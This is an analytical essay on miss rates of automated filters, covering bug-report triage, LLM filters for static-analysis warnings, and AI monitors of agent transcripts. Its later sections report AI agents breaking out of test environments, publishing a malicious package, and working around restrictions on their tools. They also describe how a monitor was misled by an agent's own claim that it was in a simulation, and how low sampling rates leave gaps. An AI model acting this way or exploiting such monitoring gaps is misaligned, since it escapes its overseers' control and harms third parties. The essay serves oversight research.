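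Labels of harmful prompts have similar problems. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a set of borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier appeared to get wrong. When people relabelled them, 27.5% switched between harmful and harmless. By the new labels, the classifier had presumably been right about those prompts.

Label errors can also hide misses. About half of the Kentucky test reports had no human review. Hands and colleagues labeled these reports not reportable because the registry's previous filter, trained on reports from Seattle, had classed them that way. If the new filter also discarded a real cancer report among them, the test counted the discard as correct. That half of the test therefore could not reveal any misses by the new filter.

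The review of 600 reports is only partly reassuring, because the sample is too small to rule out a much higher miss rate. Among the 300 labelled not reportable, the specialists found one true report, which the new filter had passed. The filter would have discarded roughly 270 of the 300. None of those were true reports, but that result is still compatible with a rate of about 1%. In the whole test, the filter discarded about 238,000 reports labelled not reportable, so up to 2,600 of them could be hidden misses. With that many, the miss rate would be about 2%, some 40 times the corrected figure.

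When human labellers make the same mistakes as the filter, the measured miss rate is too low. Suppose there are 200 true reports and the labeller overlooks 40. If the 40 are random, the measured rate stays roughly right, because the labeller overlooks similar proportions of the reports the filter kept and the ones it discarded. But if they are the 40 subtlest reports and the filter discards all of them too, those misses aren't counted. If the filter also discards 10 of the other 160, it will appear to miss 6% (10 of 160) when it really misses 25% (50 of 200). Shared mistakes are likely when the filter has learned from the labeller's past verdicts, or when some reports are hard for everyone.

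METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has estimated how many such errors its own labels contain. It presumes that 8,229 of its 10,919 transcripts of AI agents are benign, but nobody has thoroughly checked them. Based on the transcripts that people did review, METR expects about 6% of these benign labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. The collection has only about 170 confirmed examples of problem behaviour that METR did not deliberately prompt. METR tests its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts, because using the whole collection would penalise a monitor for correctly flagging mislabelled transcripts and reward it for missing them.

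### Panels, adjudication, outcomes and reproduction

Asking more people helps less when they make the same mistakes, as reviewers often do. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares the majority verdicts of people and of AI models on the intent behind conversations. In the 91 cases where the majorities differed, the human labels showed two systematic kinds of mistake, which adding more people with the same training would not fix. A panel also needs a voting rule, and the choice of rule changes the count. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the two people's labels give 93 harmful responses if both must agree and 171 if one is enough.

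Cortes and Lawrence make the more basic objection that consistent decisions can still be bad ones. For example, two committees that judged papers by the length of their reference lists would agree almost perfectly. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in reviewers' calibrated scores to personal opinion, and their simulation suggests that adding reviewers makes decisions more consistent, with diminishing returns. They also see some value in inconsistency, because when reviewers must make errors, varied errors don't shut out the same kind of paper every time.

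**Adjudication** takes less work than a full panel because a third person looks only at the cases on which two reviewers disagree. For the same reason, it can't correct a mistake that both reviewers made. At later screens, both mammogram readers cleared 2,464 of the 5,577 women whose cancer was found by the next screening round, though some of those cancers were probably not yet visible. More information doesn't always settle a dispute either. When the people responsible for NeurIPS papers on which two committees disagreed in 2021 could read the other committee's reviews, they stood by their own committee's decision in 45% of their answers and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%.

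**Later outcomes** depend less on anyone's opinion of the original report. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. Reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among the rejected papers that could still be found (0.22). The most cited of these rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers, so the reviewers had discarded some influential work. But Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and citations measure influence, which is only part of what the reviewers were looking for. Acceptance may also have increased citations, since a paper at a famous conference gets more readers. Filtering has a similar problem, because nobody follows up discarded reports and their outcomes come to light less often.

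**Reproducing** the reported fault is the best check where it is possible, which is mainly in software. If a reviewer can make the exploit work, the fault exists, whatever anyone thinks of the report or its sender. This matters because reviewers seem to take the sender into account. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared closely similar bug reports on HackerOne that received different verdicts, and found that senders with high reputations tended to do better. Judged against those verdicts, a filter that read only the text would seem to make mistakes whenever the sender's name had swayed the reviewers.

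A failed attempt to reproduce a fault proves less than a successful one, because the fault may appear only in a configuration that the reviewer did not try. Even a real fault may not make a report valid. Zheng and colleagues discuss a report that correctly showed that a website revealed the location of files on its server. The reviewer closed it because the site was outside the programme's scope. A filter that discarded this report would be wrong if the organisation wants to hear about every real fault, but not if it wants to hear only about those it has promised to act on. The organisation has to decide which it wants before it counts misses.

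## AI filtering of bug reports and code warnings

Misses should be fairly easy to count in software, because a reviewer who gets an exploit to work knows that the report was true. But the companies that filter bug reports at scale publish other figures. In November 2026, Lee wrote that HackerOne's agents, which process nearly half of its volume, match or beat the accuracy of its human analysts on clear-cut reports. HackerOne phased in automatic closing between July and September, after the agents had shown higher accuracy than its baseline. Researchers can appeal, and the company running the programme can reopen any closed report.

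None of this gives a miss rate. Nearly all reports that look like spam or duplicates should be closed, so an agent that closed every one of them would also be highly accurate. HackerOne could find a minimum number of misses by counting the automatically closed reports that were reopened and proved valid, but Lee doesn't give that number. HackenProof, another bug bounty platform, advertises more than 85,000 validated reports, more than 1,100 critical vulnerabilities and a two-hour target for first validation under the heading "Triage in Numbers", but it doesn't list a miss rate either.

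Some platforms have a person review every report. Bugcrowd states that its triage team reviews every automated submission by hand. According to Intigriti's *The AI impact*, the company's tool may suggest that a report looks invalid, but a human triager decides. If the tool wrongly flags a valid report, the report is lost only if the triager agrees.

### Elastic's pipeline

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes an AI system that filters bug reports. Elastic, which makes search and security software, received more than 1,390 bug reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, while the AI system costs about $2 per report.

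The system uses Anthropic's Claude to assess each report in eight stages. Claude summarises the report's claims and judges whether they describe a real security problem. It then works out who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has equivalent access. Next it checks whether Elastic still supports the product, scores the severity and decides whether an automatic test could reproduce the fault. In the seventh stage it recommends reproducing the fault, accepting the report as theoretical, rejecting it or asking for more information. In the eighth it checks its own analysis for bias.

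A separate Claude review then assesses the report before reading the first analysis. If the two assessments fundamentally differ, an engineer receives the report and both assessments. In testing, the second review caught errors in roughly 15% of cases. Elastic lists these errors as inflated severity scores, severity judgements anchored to the researcher's own claims, and product features mistaken for flaws. All of them make a report look more serious than it is, so the second review has proved useful mainly against false positives.

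Reproduction is the most decisive check in the pipeline, but it too can correct only wrong acceptances, not wrong rejections, because the system runs the researcher's steps on a disposable machine only if the analysis recommends it. Roughly 70% of reports fail at the analysis stage and are never tested. The tests that do run confirm the fault about half the time.

This emphasis is understandable, because language models tend to accept bug reports as true. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 and other models leaned towards accepting reports and struggled to recognise invalid ones, though a list of the usual reasons for invalidity helped. Early versions of Elastic's system adopted the report's own language without checking it in more than 30% of analyses. Good presentation has also become a poor guide to validity. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that many of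 the reports that reach the curl project are polished and technically correct but wrong about security.

Elastic addressed this by giving the model rules about Elastic's products and the historical acceptance rate for each category of report. The acceptance rates improved accuracy more than any other change, but they also make it harder for true reports to pass the filter in categories with low acceptance rates.

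The 85% agreement with human reviewers mentioned earlier was measured on 764 past reports and is compatible with very different miss rates. On a separate sample of 300 reports, five rounds of adjustment raised accuracy from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. Precision is the share of passed reports that are true, meaning here that analysts had accepted them. It doesn't directly measure how many true reports the filter rejected, and making a filter stricter often raises precision but also increases misses.

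We could calculate the miss rate from accuracy and precision if we knew the share of reports the filter passed, but Elastic doesn't give that share for the sample. If the filter passed 30%, in line with the overall rejection rate of 70%, then false reports that it passed made up 9.6% of all reports (32% of 30%). The rest of the 16% error, or 6.4% of all reports, would be misses, meaning true reports that it rejected. With 20.4% of reports true and passed, the miss rate would be about 24%. It would be 41% if the filter passed only 20% of reports, and 11% if it passed 40%.

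When Elastic ran the system over its full history of 3,317 reports, it found a weakness that the sample had not shown. The system missed more reports than expected of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The rules had made the model too likely to reject such reports. A sample of 300 might contain 15 reports of a given kind, five of them true, and five are too few to estimate a miss rate. Elastic then added examples from its history and adjusted the thresholds for individual categories, but it has not published the miss rate before or after these changes.

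HackerOne's AI screens reports first, and only those it marks for validation enter Elastic's pipeline. An engineer makes the final decision on every report that enters, and Elastic writes that it is not comfortable letting AI close reports on its own. If HackerOne's AI wrongly holds back a true report, the production figures that Elastic plans to publish will not include that miss.

### Why dismissing is harder than confirming

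A single run that triggers a bug proves that the bug exists, but to dismiss a report as false, a reviewer has to show that the bug cannot occur in any run. An engineer can test a model's argument that a bug is real by trying the exploit. Even a thousand runs without the bug don't rule it out, however, because the next input might trigger it.

Some reports can be closed on little evidence. A single earlier report of the same fault justifies closing a duplicate, and a single line in the programme's rules can put a report out of scope. Closing a report because the filter found no way for the fault to happen is harder to justify.

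Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, deliberately report anything that might be wrong. Most of their warnings are therefore false alarms, and developers increasingly ask language models to remove them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Android audio driver. The driver reads a number supplied by the user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and then uses it as the limit of a loop that writes into an array with 16 slots. A detector warned that the loop could write past the end of the array. The check comes immediately before the loop, so the warning looks like a false alarm.

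The warning was correct. The number arrives as a signed 64-bit integer, and the check has no lower limit, so a negative number passes. The driver then stores the number in a 32-bit integer, which keeps only the lower half of its bits. If an attacker supplies −4,294,967,279, the number passes the check and is shortened to 17, so the loop writes to a seventeenth slot that does not exist. Both an earlier AI filter and human reviewers had overlooked this bug, although the manufacturer had already issued a fix. The argument for dismissing the warning was sound for every ordinary input, but the number's type, which refuted it, was defined elsewhere in the code.

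### What happened to 40 confirmed kernel bugs

In EVIDENT, a system built by Li and colleagues, a language model writes a harness, a small program that recreates the surroundings of the code that triggered the warning. An analysis tool called Frama-C/Eva, rather than the model, then determines whether the error is possible by working out which values the variables could take. The harness must let numeric inputs from outside take any value their type allows, so the model cannot simply assume that users will enter a number between 0 and 16.

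EVIDENT automatically checks the harness for mistakes that could hide a bug. It tests whether the setup code has narrowed the inputs, whether the analysis reaches the suspicious operation, and whether the analysis skips any step in the data path that the detector traced. EVIDENT discards a warning only if the harness passes these checks and the analysis rules out the error. If the analysis fails or times out, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

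The test used 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with two filters in which a language model makes the decision. One was BugLens, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, and the other was Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which could search the complete kernel source. Each filter judged every warning three times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

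| Filter | Model | False alarms removed | Bugs lost | Miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 124 (78%) | 18 | 45% (31–60%) |
| Codex, told to avoid misses | GPT-5.5 | 123 (77%) | 11 | 28% (16–43%) |
| BugLens | GPT-5.5 | 127 (79%) | 14 | 35% (22–50%) |
| BugLens | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 127 (79%) | 14 | 35% (22–50%) |
| BugLens | GLM-5.1 | 132 (83%) | 17 | 43% (29–58%) |
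| BugLens | GPT-5.4 mini | 28 (18%) | 4 | 10% (4–23%) |
| EVIDENT | GPT-5.5 | 102 (64%) | 0 | 0% (0–9%) |
| EVIDENT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 (61%) | 0 | 0% (0–9%) |
| EVIDENT | GLM-5.1 | 94 (59%) | 0 | 0% (0–9%) |
| EVIDENT | GPT-5.4 mini | 78 (49%) | 0 | 0% (0–9%) |

With GPT-5.5, the filters that let the model decide which warnings to discard lost between 11 and 18 of the 40 bugs. One of these filters, BugLens, had higher overall accuracy than EVIDENT (76.5% versus 71.0%), and about 90% of its discards were correct. But reviewers using BugLens would read 59 warnings and find 26 bugs, while reviewers using EVIDENT would read 98 and find all 40.

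BugLens's miss rate with GPT-5.4 mini was low, at 10%, partly because the filter discarded only 32 warnings. Discarding 32 at random would have lost six or seven bugs, compared with the four that BugLens lost. EVIDENT, using the same model, discarded 78 warnings and lost no bugs.

Telling Codex to avoid misses saved seven bugs and left people only one more false alarm to read, although some of the gain may be luck because there were so few bugs. The filter still lost more than a quarter of the bugs. Codex could also abstain, and the five warnings on which its two versions abstained were all confirmed bugs, as were the two that BugLens left undecided with GLM-5.1. An organisation that discarded "uncertain" warnings would have lost these bugs too.

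Li and colleagues also removed parts of EVIDENT to see which ones kept it from discarding real bugs. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and nothing checked the harness, the system removed 116 false alarms but also discarded nine real bugs, eight of them because the model had assumed too narrow a range. Requiring the full range of inputs reduced the losses to one, and checking the harness reduced them to zero. In another version, GPT-5.5 saw the complete analysis and made the final decision itself. It removed four fewer false alarms than EVIDENT and lost four bugs. It lost three of them by reasoning wrongly about how C handles integers, and the fourth by dismissing an alarm that the analysis had raised.

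A filter that loses none of 40 bugs could still have a true miss rate of up to 9%, and testing four models does not narrow that range much because all four faced the same bugs. One detector supplied 39 of the 40. Li and colleagues developed the harness checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model, so the checks may work less well on new code. EVIDENT also doesn't prove that a harness preserves every way of triggering a bug, since its checks cover only certain kinds of mistake. But EVIDENT's advantage over the filters that let a strong model decide is too large to be chance. EVIDENT takes about ten minutes per warning and costs about $0.50, compared with about $1.20 for Codex.

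### False assurances

In the audio driver, the check before the loop seemed to guarantee that the code was safe. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how models respond when such a guarantee is false. The study used 11 model configurations from four vendors and 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The model judged whether a function was vulnerable, given the code and notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others described a missing check as present or an existing check as missing. The model could refute the false notes by reading the function. For example, one false note cited a check on a line that contained only a return statement.

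False assurances made several models miss real vulnerabilities. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they lowered detection by 19 percentage points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, by 14 for qwen3.7-flash and by 13 for qwen3.7-max. For deepseek-chat, detection fell from 75% to 64%. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The main comparisons use only 83 vulnerable functions, so the effect size for any one model is uncertain. But Liu and Gao fixed their hypothesis before running seven of the models, and on average false assurances swayed those seven more than false alarms did.

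The models often failed to check assurances even when they were capable of it. In its ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of false alarms but perhaps only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. They suggest that models start searching when told something is missing but stop when told it is present. The models in the security alert experiment described earlier may have made a similar mistake when they took an empty search result as reassurance.

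Models' tendency to check alarms may help them filter code warnings, but it can also lead them to reject true ones. In the same exercise, deepseek-chat wrongly refuted 45% of true statements that a function failed to guarantee something, but only 2% of true statements that a check was present. Not every missing guarantee is a vulnerability, but a filter that made the same errors would tend to dismiss true warnings.

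Attempts to correct the problem had mixed results. Rewording assurances as claims for the model to verify raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only seven points on new functions, which could easily have been chance. Liu and Gao then had the model check every claim in a separate step and showed it which ones the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by about five points when the notes were true, but neither change was statistically significant.

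The false notes were artificial, and the models saw each function in isolation. Most of the models also ran with reasoning off, so stronger configurations might be harder to mislead. But a real mistake by an analysis tool may be harder to refute than a reference to the wrong line. A filter that receives statements such as "this input has already been validated" should probably verify them before using them to discard anything.

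### What industrial studies call high recall

Several studies of the same kind of filter report much better results. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 433 warnings about advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent, of which 105 were real bugs. The best method removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms "while maintaining high recall". Recall was 75% to 88%, depending on the model, so the filter lost 12% to 25% of the real bugs, or about 13 to 26 of them. The 95% intervals for the share lost are roughly 7% to 20% for the best model and 17% to 34% for the worst. The worst model's interval overlaps considerably with the results for GPT-5.5 on kernel drivers.

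The models differed mostly in their cut-off for dismissing a report. The published rates imply that all four separated real bugs from false alarms about equally well, with a d′ of about 2.7 to 2.9. GPT-4o removed 98% of false alarms and missed 25% of bugs, while Claude Opus 4 removed 94% and missed 12%. We would expect about the same difference from moving the cut-off on a single filter.

Separation differs greatly between methods and between studies. The best Tencent method gives the model constraints that program analysis derived from the path leading to the suspected error. When the same four models received only a basic prompt, d′ was about 0.3 to 0.4, so they could hardly tell real bugs from false alarms. For GPT-5.5 on the kernel warnings, d′ was about 0.9 to 1.3 in the filters that let the model decide. GPT-5.5 is much newer than the models in the Tencent study, so the difference between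 the studies must come mainly from the methods and the warnings.

The Tencent warnings were probably easier to judge than those in the kernel drivers. They covered three common types of error, including division by zero, on which most of the methods did best. Du and colleagues also left out warnings with incomplete code and warnings that the reviewers were still unsure about. In the kernel drivers, the facts needed to judge a warning are often far from the suspicious line, and an attacker can choose the inputs.

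The reference verdicts may also make the Tencent filters look more accurate than they are. They come from the company's routine review, in which a developer reads every warning and a second reviewer rechecks those the developer dismissed. If both missed a bug like the one in the audio driver, a filter that discarded the warning would be scored as correct. Du and colleagues consider such errors highly unlikely because Tencent puts security first. But the warnings in their data had no independent test comparable to reproducing an exploit.

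Du and colleagues suggest that the best method could replace at least one of the two rounds of review. If it replaced only one, a person would still read every warning it rejected and could catch the bugs it missed. If it replaced both, about 15 of the 105 bugs would be lost at the 86% recall of the version they recommend for this purpose. Accuracy would be a poor measure of these losses, since LineVul, an older detector in the study, was 76% accurate despite calling every warning a false alarm.

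*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) reports recall and precision above 90% for its best models. Ten models were each given the warnings, the path of the suspicious data, and guidance on the type of vulnerability. On warnings from seven real open-source projects, GPT-5 had a recall of 91.4%, so it missed about 9% of the real vulnerabilities. The reported scores imply that almost none of the warnings it kept were false. On the OWASP benchmark, a standard collection of Java test programs, the highest recall of any model was 90%.

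Good results on the benchmark did not always carry over to real projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 on the Java programs but 0.37 on the real projects. The model could score that low by missing most of the vulnerabilities or by keeping too many false alarms. These errors would have very different consequences for an organisation that let the model discard warnings. Before adopting such a filter, the organisation would need to test it on its own code and count the true warnings it discards.

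## AI monitors that choose which agent transcripts people read

Unlike a bug report, which contains a claim that someone can test, a transcript of an AI agent's work only records the agent's instructions, reasoning and commands, sometimes over many hours. A monitor has to judge whether anything in it should worry the people in charge. A true report here is a transcript in which the agent did something they would want to know about, such as breaking into a system without permission. These transcripts are so rare that even a careful organisation will struggle to count the ones its monitor misses.

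OpenAI runs a monitor over the coding agents that its staff use, and published some results in March 2026. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the defences. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

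None of these figures is a miss rate. Suppose the monitor read 30 million sessions and 500 of its alerts were real problems. If one in 100,000 of the unflagged sessions also contained a real problem, the monitor missed about 300, a miss rate of about 38%. If one in a million did, it missed about 30, a miss rate of about 6%. Someone who read 10,000 random unflagged sessions would probably find no problems in either case.

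The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found further incidents. This is encouraging, but it says little about how well the monitor catches problems that employees would not notice. Red-teaming could be more informative, because the testers know which sessions contain the misbehaviour they provoked. The share of those sessions that raises no alert is a true miss rate, though only for the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of.

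### Coverage times sensitivity

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from controls that block an action before it takes effect. The after-the-fact monitors are Claude models, and Anthropic shows them only samples of most kinds of internal traffic. The table gives the sampling rates that rud.is lists. Its last column is an illustration based on an assumed 90% detection rate for the concerning actions a monitor reads.

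| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Coverage | Share of concerning actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | 100% | 90% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 4.5% |
| Consequential actions, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 22.5% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 0.18% |
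| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.018% |

The share of concerning actions that a monitor finds is its coverage times its sensitivity. For the consequential actions of coding agents, this is 25% × 90% = 22.5%, so this monitor would miss 77.5% of the concerning ones. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would increase the share found to only 25%, while doubling its coverage would increase it to 50% × 90% = 45%. A monitor with 60% sensitivity would find 60% of the concerning actions if it read everything, so a cheap model with full coverage can find more than an excellent one that Anthropic can afford to run on only a quarter of the traffic.

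The overall miss rate for coding agents is probably lower than 77.5%, because the first row of the table seems to include much of the same work. But the monitor with full coverage has the least context. It reads what the agent wrote without the prompt, so it may not be able to distinguish a deletion the user requested from one the agent decided on alone.

Multiplying coverage by sensitivity also treats each concerning action as a separate case, but an agent that misbehaves for hours gives the monitor many chances to catch it. If a session contains ten concerning actions and the monitor has an independent 22.5% chance of catching each, the probability that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.775¹⁰, or 92%. At 0.2% coverage, the same calculation gives 1.8%. Monitoring prompts also helps because an agent's prompt usually contains the session so far, which is presumably why about half of the text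 from agent software reaches the prompt-and-output monitor at some point. However, the chances are not really independent, because something in a session that causes the monitor to miss one action will probably cause it to miss another a few actions later.

A second AI stage then removes false alarms from the flagged transcripts, leaving about 50 a week for researchers to read. This stage has its own miss rate. If it keeps 90% of the true reports it receives, the share of concerning actions that reach a person falls from 22.5% to about 20%. The 50 may be the number that pass the filter, or it may be the number researchers have time to read. In the second case, the cut-off has to rise as traffic grows, which will raise the miss rate even though nobody has changed the monitor.

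Outsiders have only partly checked this system. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the pipeline in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the relevant part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked from the report alone and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

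The sampling rates are from the summer. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had extended this monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. It had also built a classifier that monitors tests in real time. When an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Transcripts that the first search left out

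Anthropic made those changes after finding that its models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of the transcripts.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the attacks were discovered. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar incidents. In these tests, Claude has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

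Anthropic used an AI-assisted search to review 141,006 runs and within a day had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed anything in the weeks or months since the incidents. This is a strong argument for running such searches.

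It also missed a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. The model then broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

The first search seems never to have examined this transcript, so it did not misjudge it. Anthropic explained in September that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an "agentic search", a search run by an AI agent. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for an independent investigation by METR, and they found the fourth incident when they scanned it.

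This was still a false negative by an AI filter, but testing the monitor would not reveal it. Anthropic could have checked the verdicts on all 141,006 runs, found every one correct, and still not known about the January omission. That total covered only what the search had gathered, and nobody had an independent count of what it should have gathered. The omission was discovered only because an outside investigator needed the files.

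Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training tasks, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity. Reading the 9.2 million at five minutes each would have taken people about 380 working years.

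The initial scan discarded about 472 million transcripts using a crude rule, which should work well for this purpose because an agent that attacks a system over the internet will usually leave an address in its transcript. Claude's review of the rest is harder to assess. It found all four known incidents, but by the same 95% interval used for the kernel bugs, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 49%. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. The search would probably have found a fifth incident that looked like them, but we can be less confident that it would have found one that looked different.

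The result also depends on what counts as a true report. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases that Anthropic considers much less serious than the four incidents and that had minimal effects. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. A monitor searching for severe incidents could correctly leave these cases out, but each omission would be a false negative if it were searching for any unauthorised action.

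Reviewers can check network logs as well as transcripts. A test environment meant to be sealed should produce no outbound network traffic, so a simple log could have exposed the misconfiguration without an AI model interpreting Claude's behaviour. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone collected such logs, who was responsible for reviewing them, and whether anyone saw unusual activity before 23 July. The office said Anthropic's earlier response had not addressed the last question.

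### Flags that reached nobody

On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting disabled both blocking and logging. This failure was worse in one respect, because the company lost the flags themselves. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges while the setting was in place. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and according to The Next Web, many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about.

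A review team can't tell from an empty queue whether there is nothing to find or the connection has broken. Even a perfect classifier doesn't help if its results never reach the reviewers. The easiest protection is probably to send a known harmful request through each platform every day and check that it arrives in the queue. This test would have exposed this fault within a day.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 for its later scan of the stored conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

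Reading flagged transcripts could not reveal what the scan missed, but the red-teaming might. If Anthropic knows how many transcripts in the period contained a deliberate attempt to get dangerous help, it can calculate what share the scan flagged. Anthropic has another argument that little harm resulted, which does not depend on the scan. Real help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained work, and most of the conversations were short.

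In its previous risk report, in February, the company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Because of this episode, it now thinks it more likely that there are other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about. That seems right, because an organisation's estimate of its monitor's miss rate can't include traffic it has forgotten about.

### Replaying the monitors on known incidents

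The incidents gave Anthropic confirmed cases of real misbehaviour, which monitoring rarely provides. In its September assessment, Anthropic ran several of its safeguards over the transcripts of the first three incidents to see which would have caught them. None of these safeguards had been running during the original tests.

The most serious transcript came from Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it identified the company as real.

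| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact monitor | Probably missed (about 1% of actions flagged) | Caught (about 50% of actions flagged during the attack) | Caught |
| Auto mode, which can deny each action in advance | Caught (66% of actions denied) | Caught (55% denied) | Mostly missed (7% denied) |
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Caught (over 40% of turns flagged) | Caught (over 40%) | Caught (over 40%) |

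The after-the-fact monitor in the table is the pipeline from the Risk Report, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads first and a second stage filters its flags. It missed the worst of the three incidents because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the model's actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

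This resembles the effect of false assurances on code filters, except that here the agent under review supplied the assurance. The transcript contained evidence that the assurance was false. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands without the rest of the session, the copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the attack.

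People made a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic's staff read the relevant transcript and reported that Claude believed it was in a simulation. By September they had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had relied too heavily on the model's own account. They had noticed the incident but underrated it, and a reviewer who does the same with a less dramatic transcript may well close the case.

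The research model's transcript is a good argument against hiding the reasoning from the monitor. The monitor flagged the incident, but the commands and results alone did not make the harm clear. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. A monitor could read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and pass it on to a person if either reading raises a flag. This would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would also roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms.

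Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product, failed on a different transcript. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and that auto mode is instructed not to block the intended activity of such exercises. Because the two safeguards missed different incidents, using both would have caught all three. But three incidents are far too few to show that the safeguards' errors generally differ. One miss in three is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 6% to 79%.

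The cybersecurity classifiers caught every incident, the best result in the table, but they would be almost useless for choosing which of these tests people should read. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, probably because the instructions describe an attack, and they flagged many turns before Claude had reached the internet. They would presumably flag a harmless exercise just as quickly. A filter that flagged every transcript would also catch every incident. Anthropic does not use the classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. They can be much more selective with ordinary customers, who have less reason to attack anything.

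Anthropic's newest blocking monitors also reliably catch all of this behaviour. But the company built them in response to these incidents, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of behaviour.

These replays also assume that the monitor reads everything. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating were in the category of traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 150 actions between discovering the real company and the end of its access. If the monitor had read a random 0.2% of those actions and flagged half of what it read, it would have had about a 14% chance of raising at least one flag. For Mythos 5, where the monitor flagged about 1% of actions, the chance would have been well below 1% for an attack of the same length.

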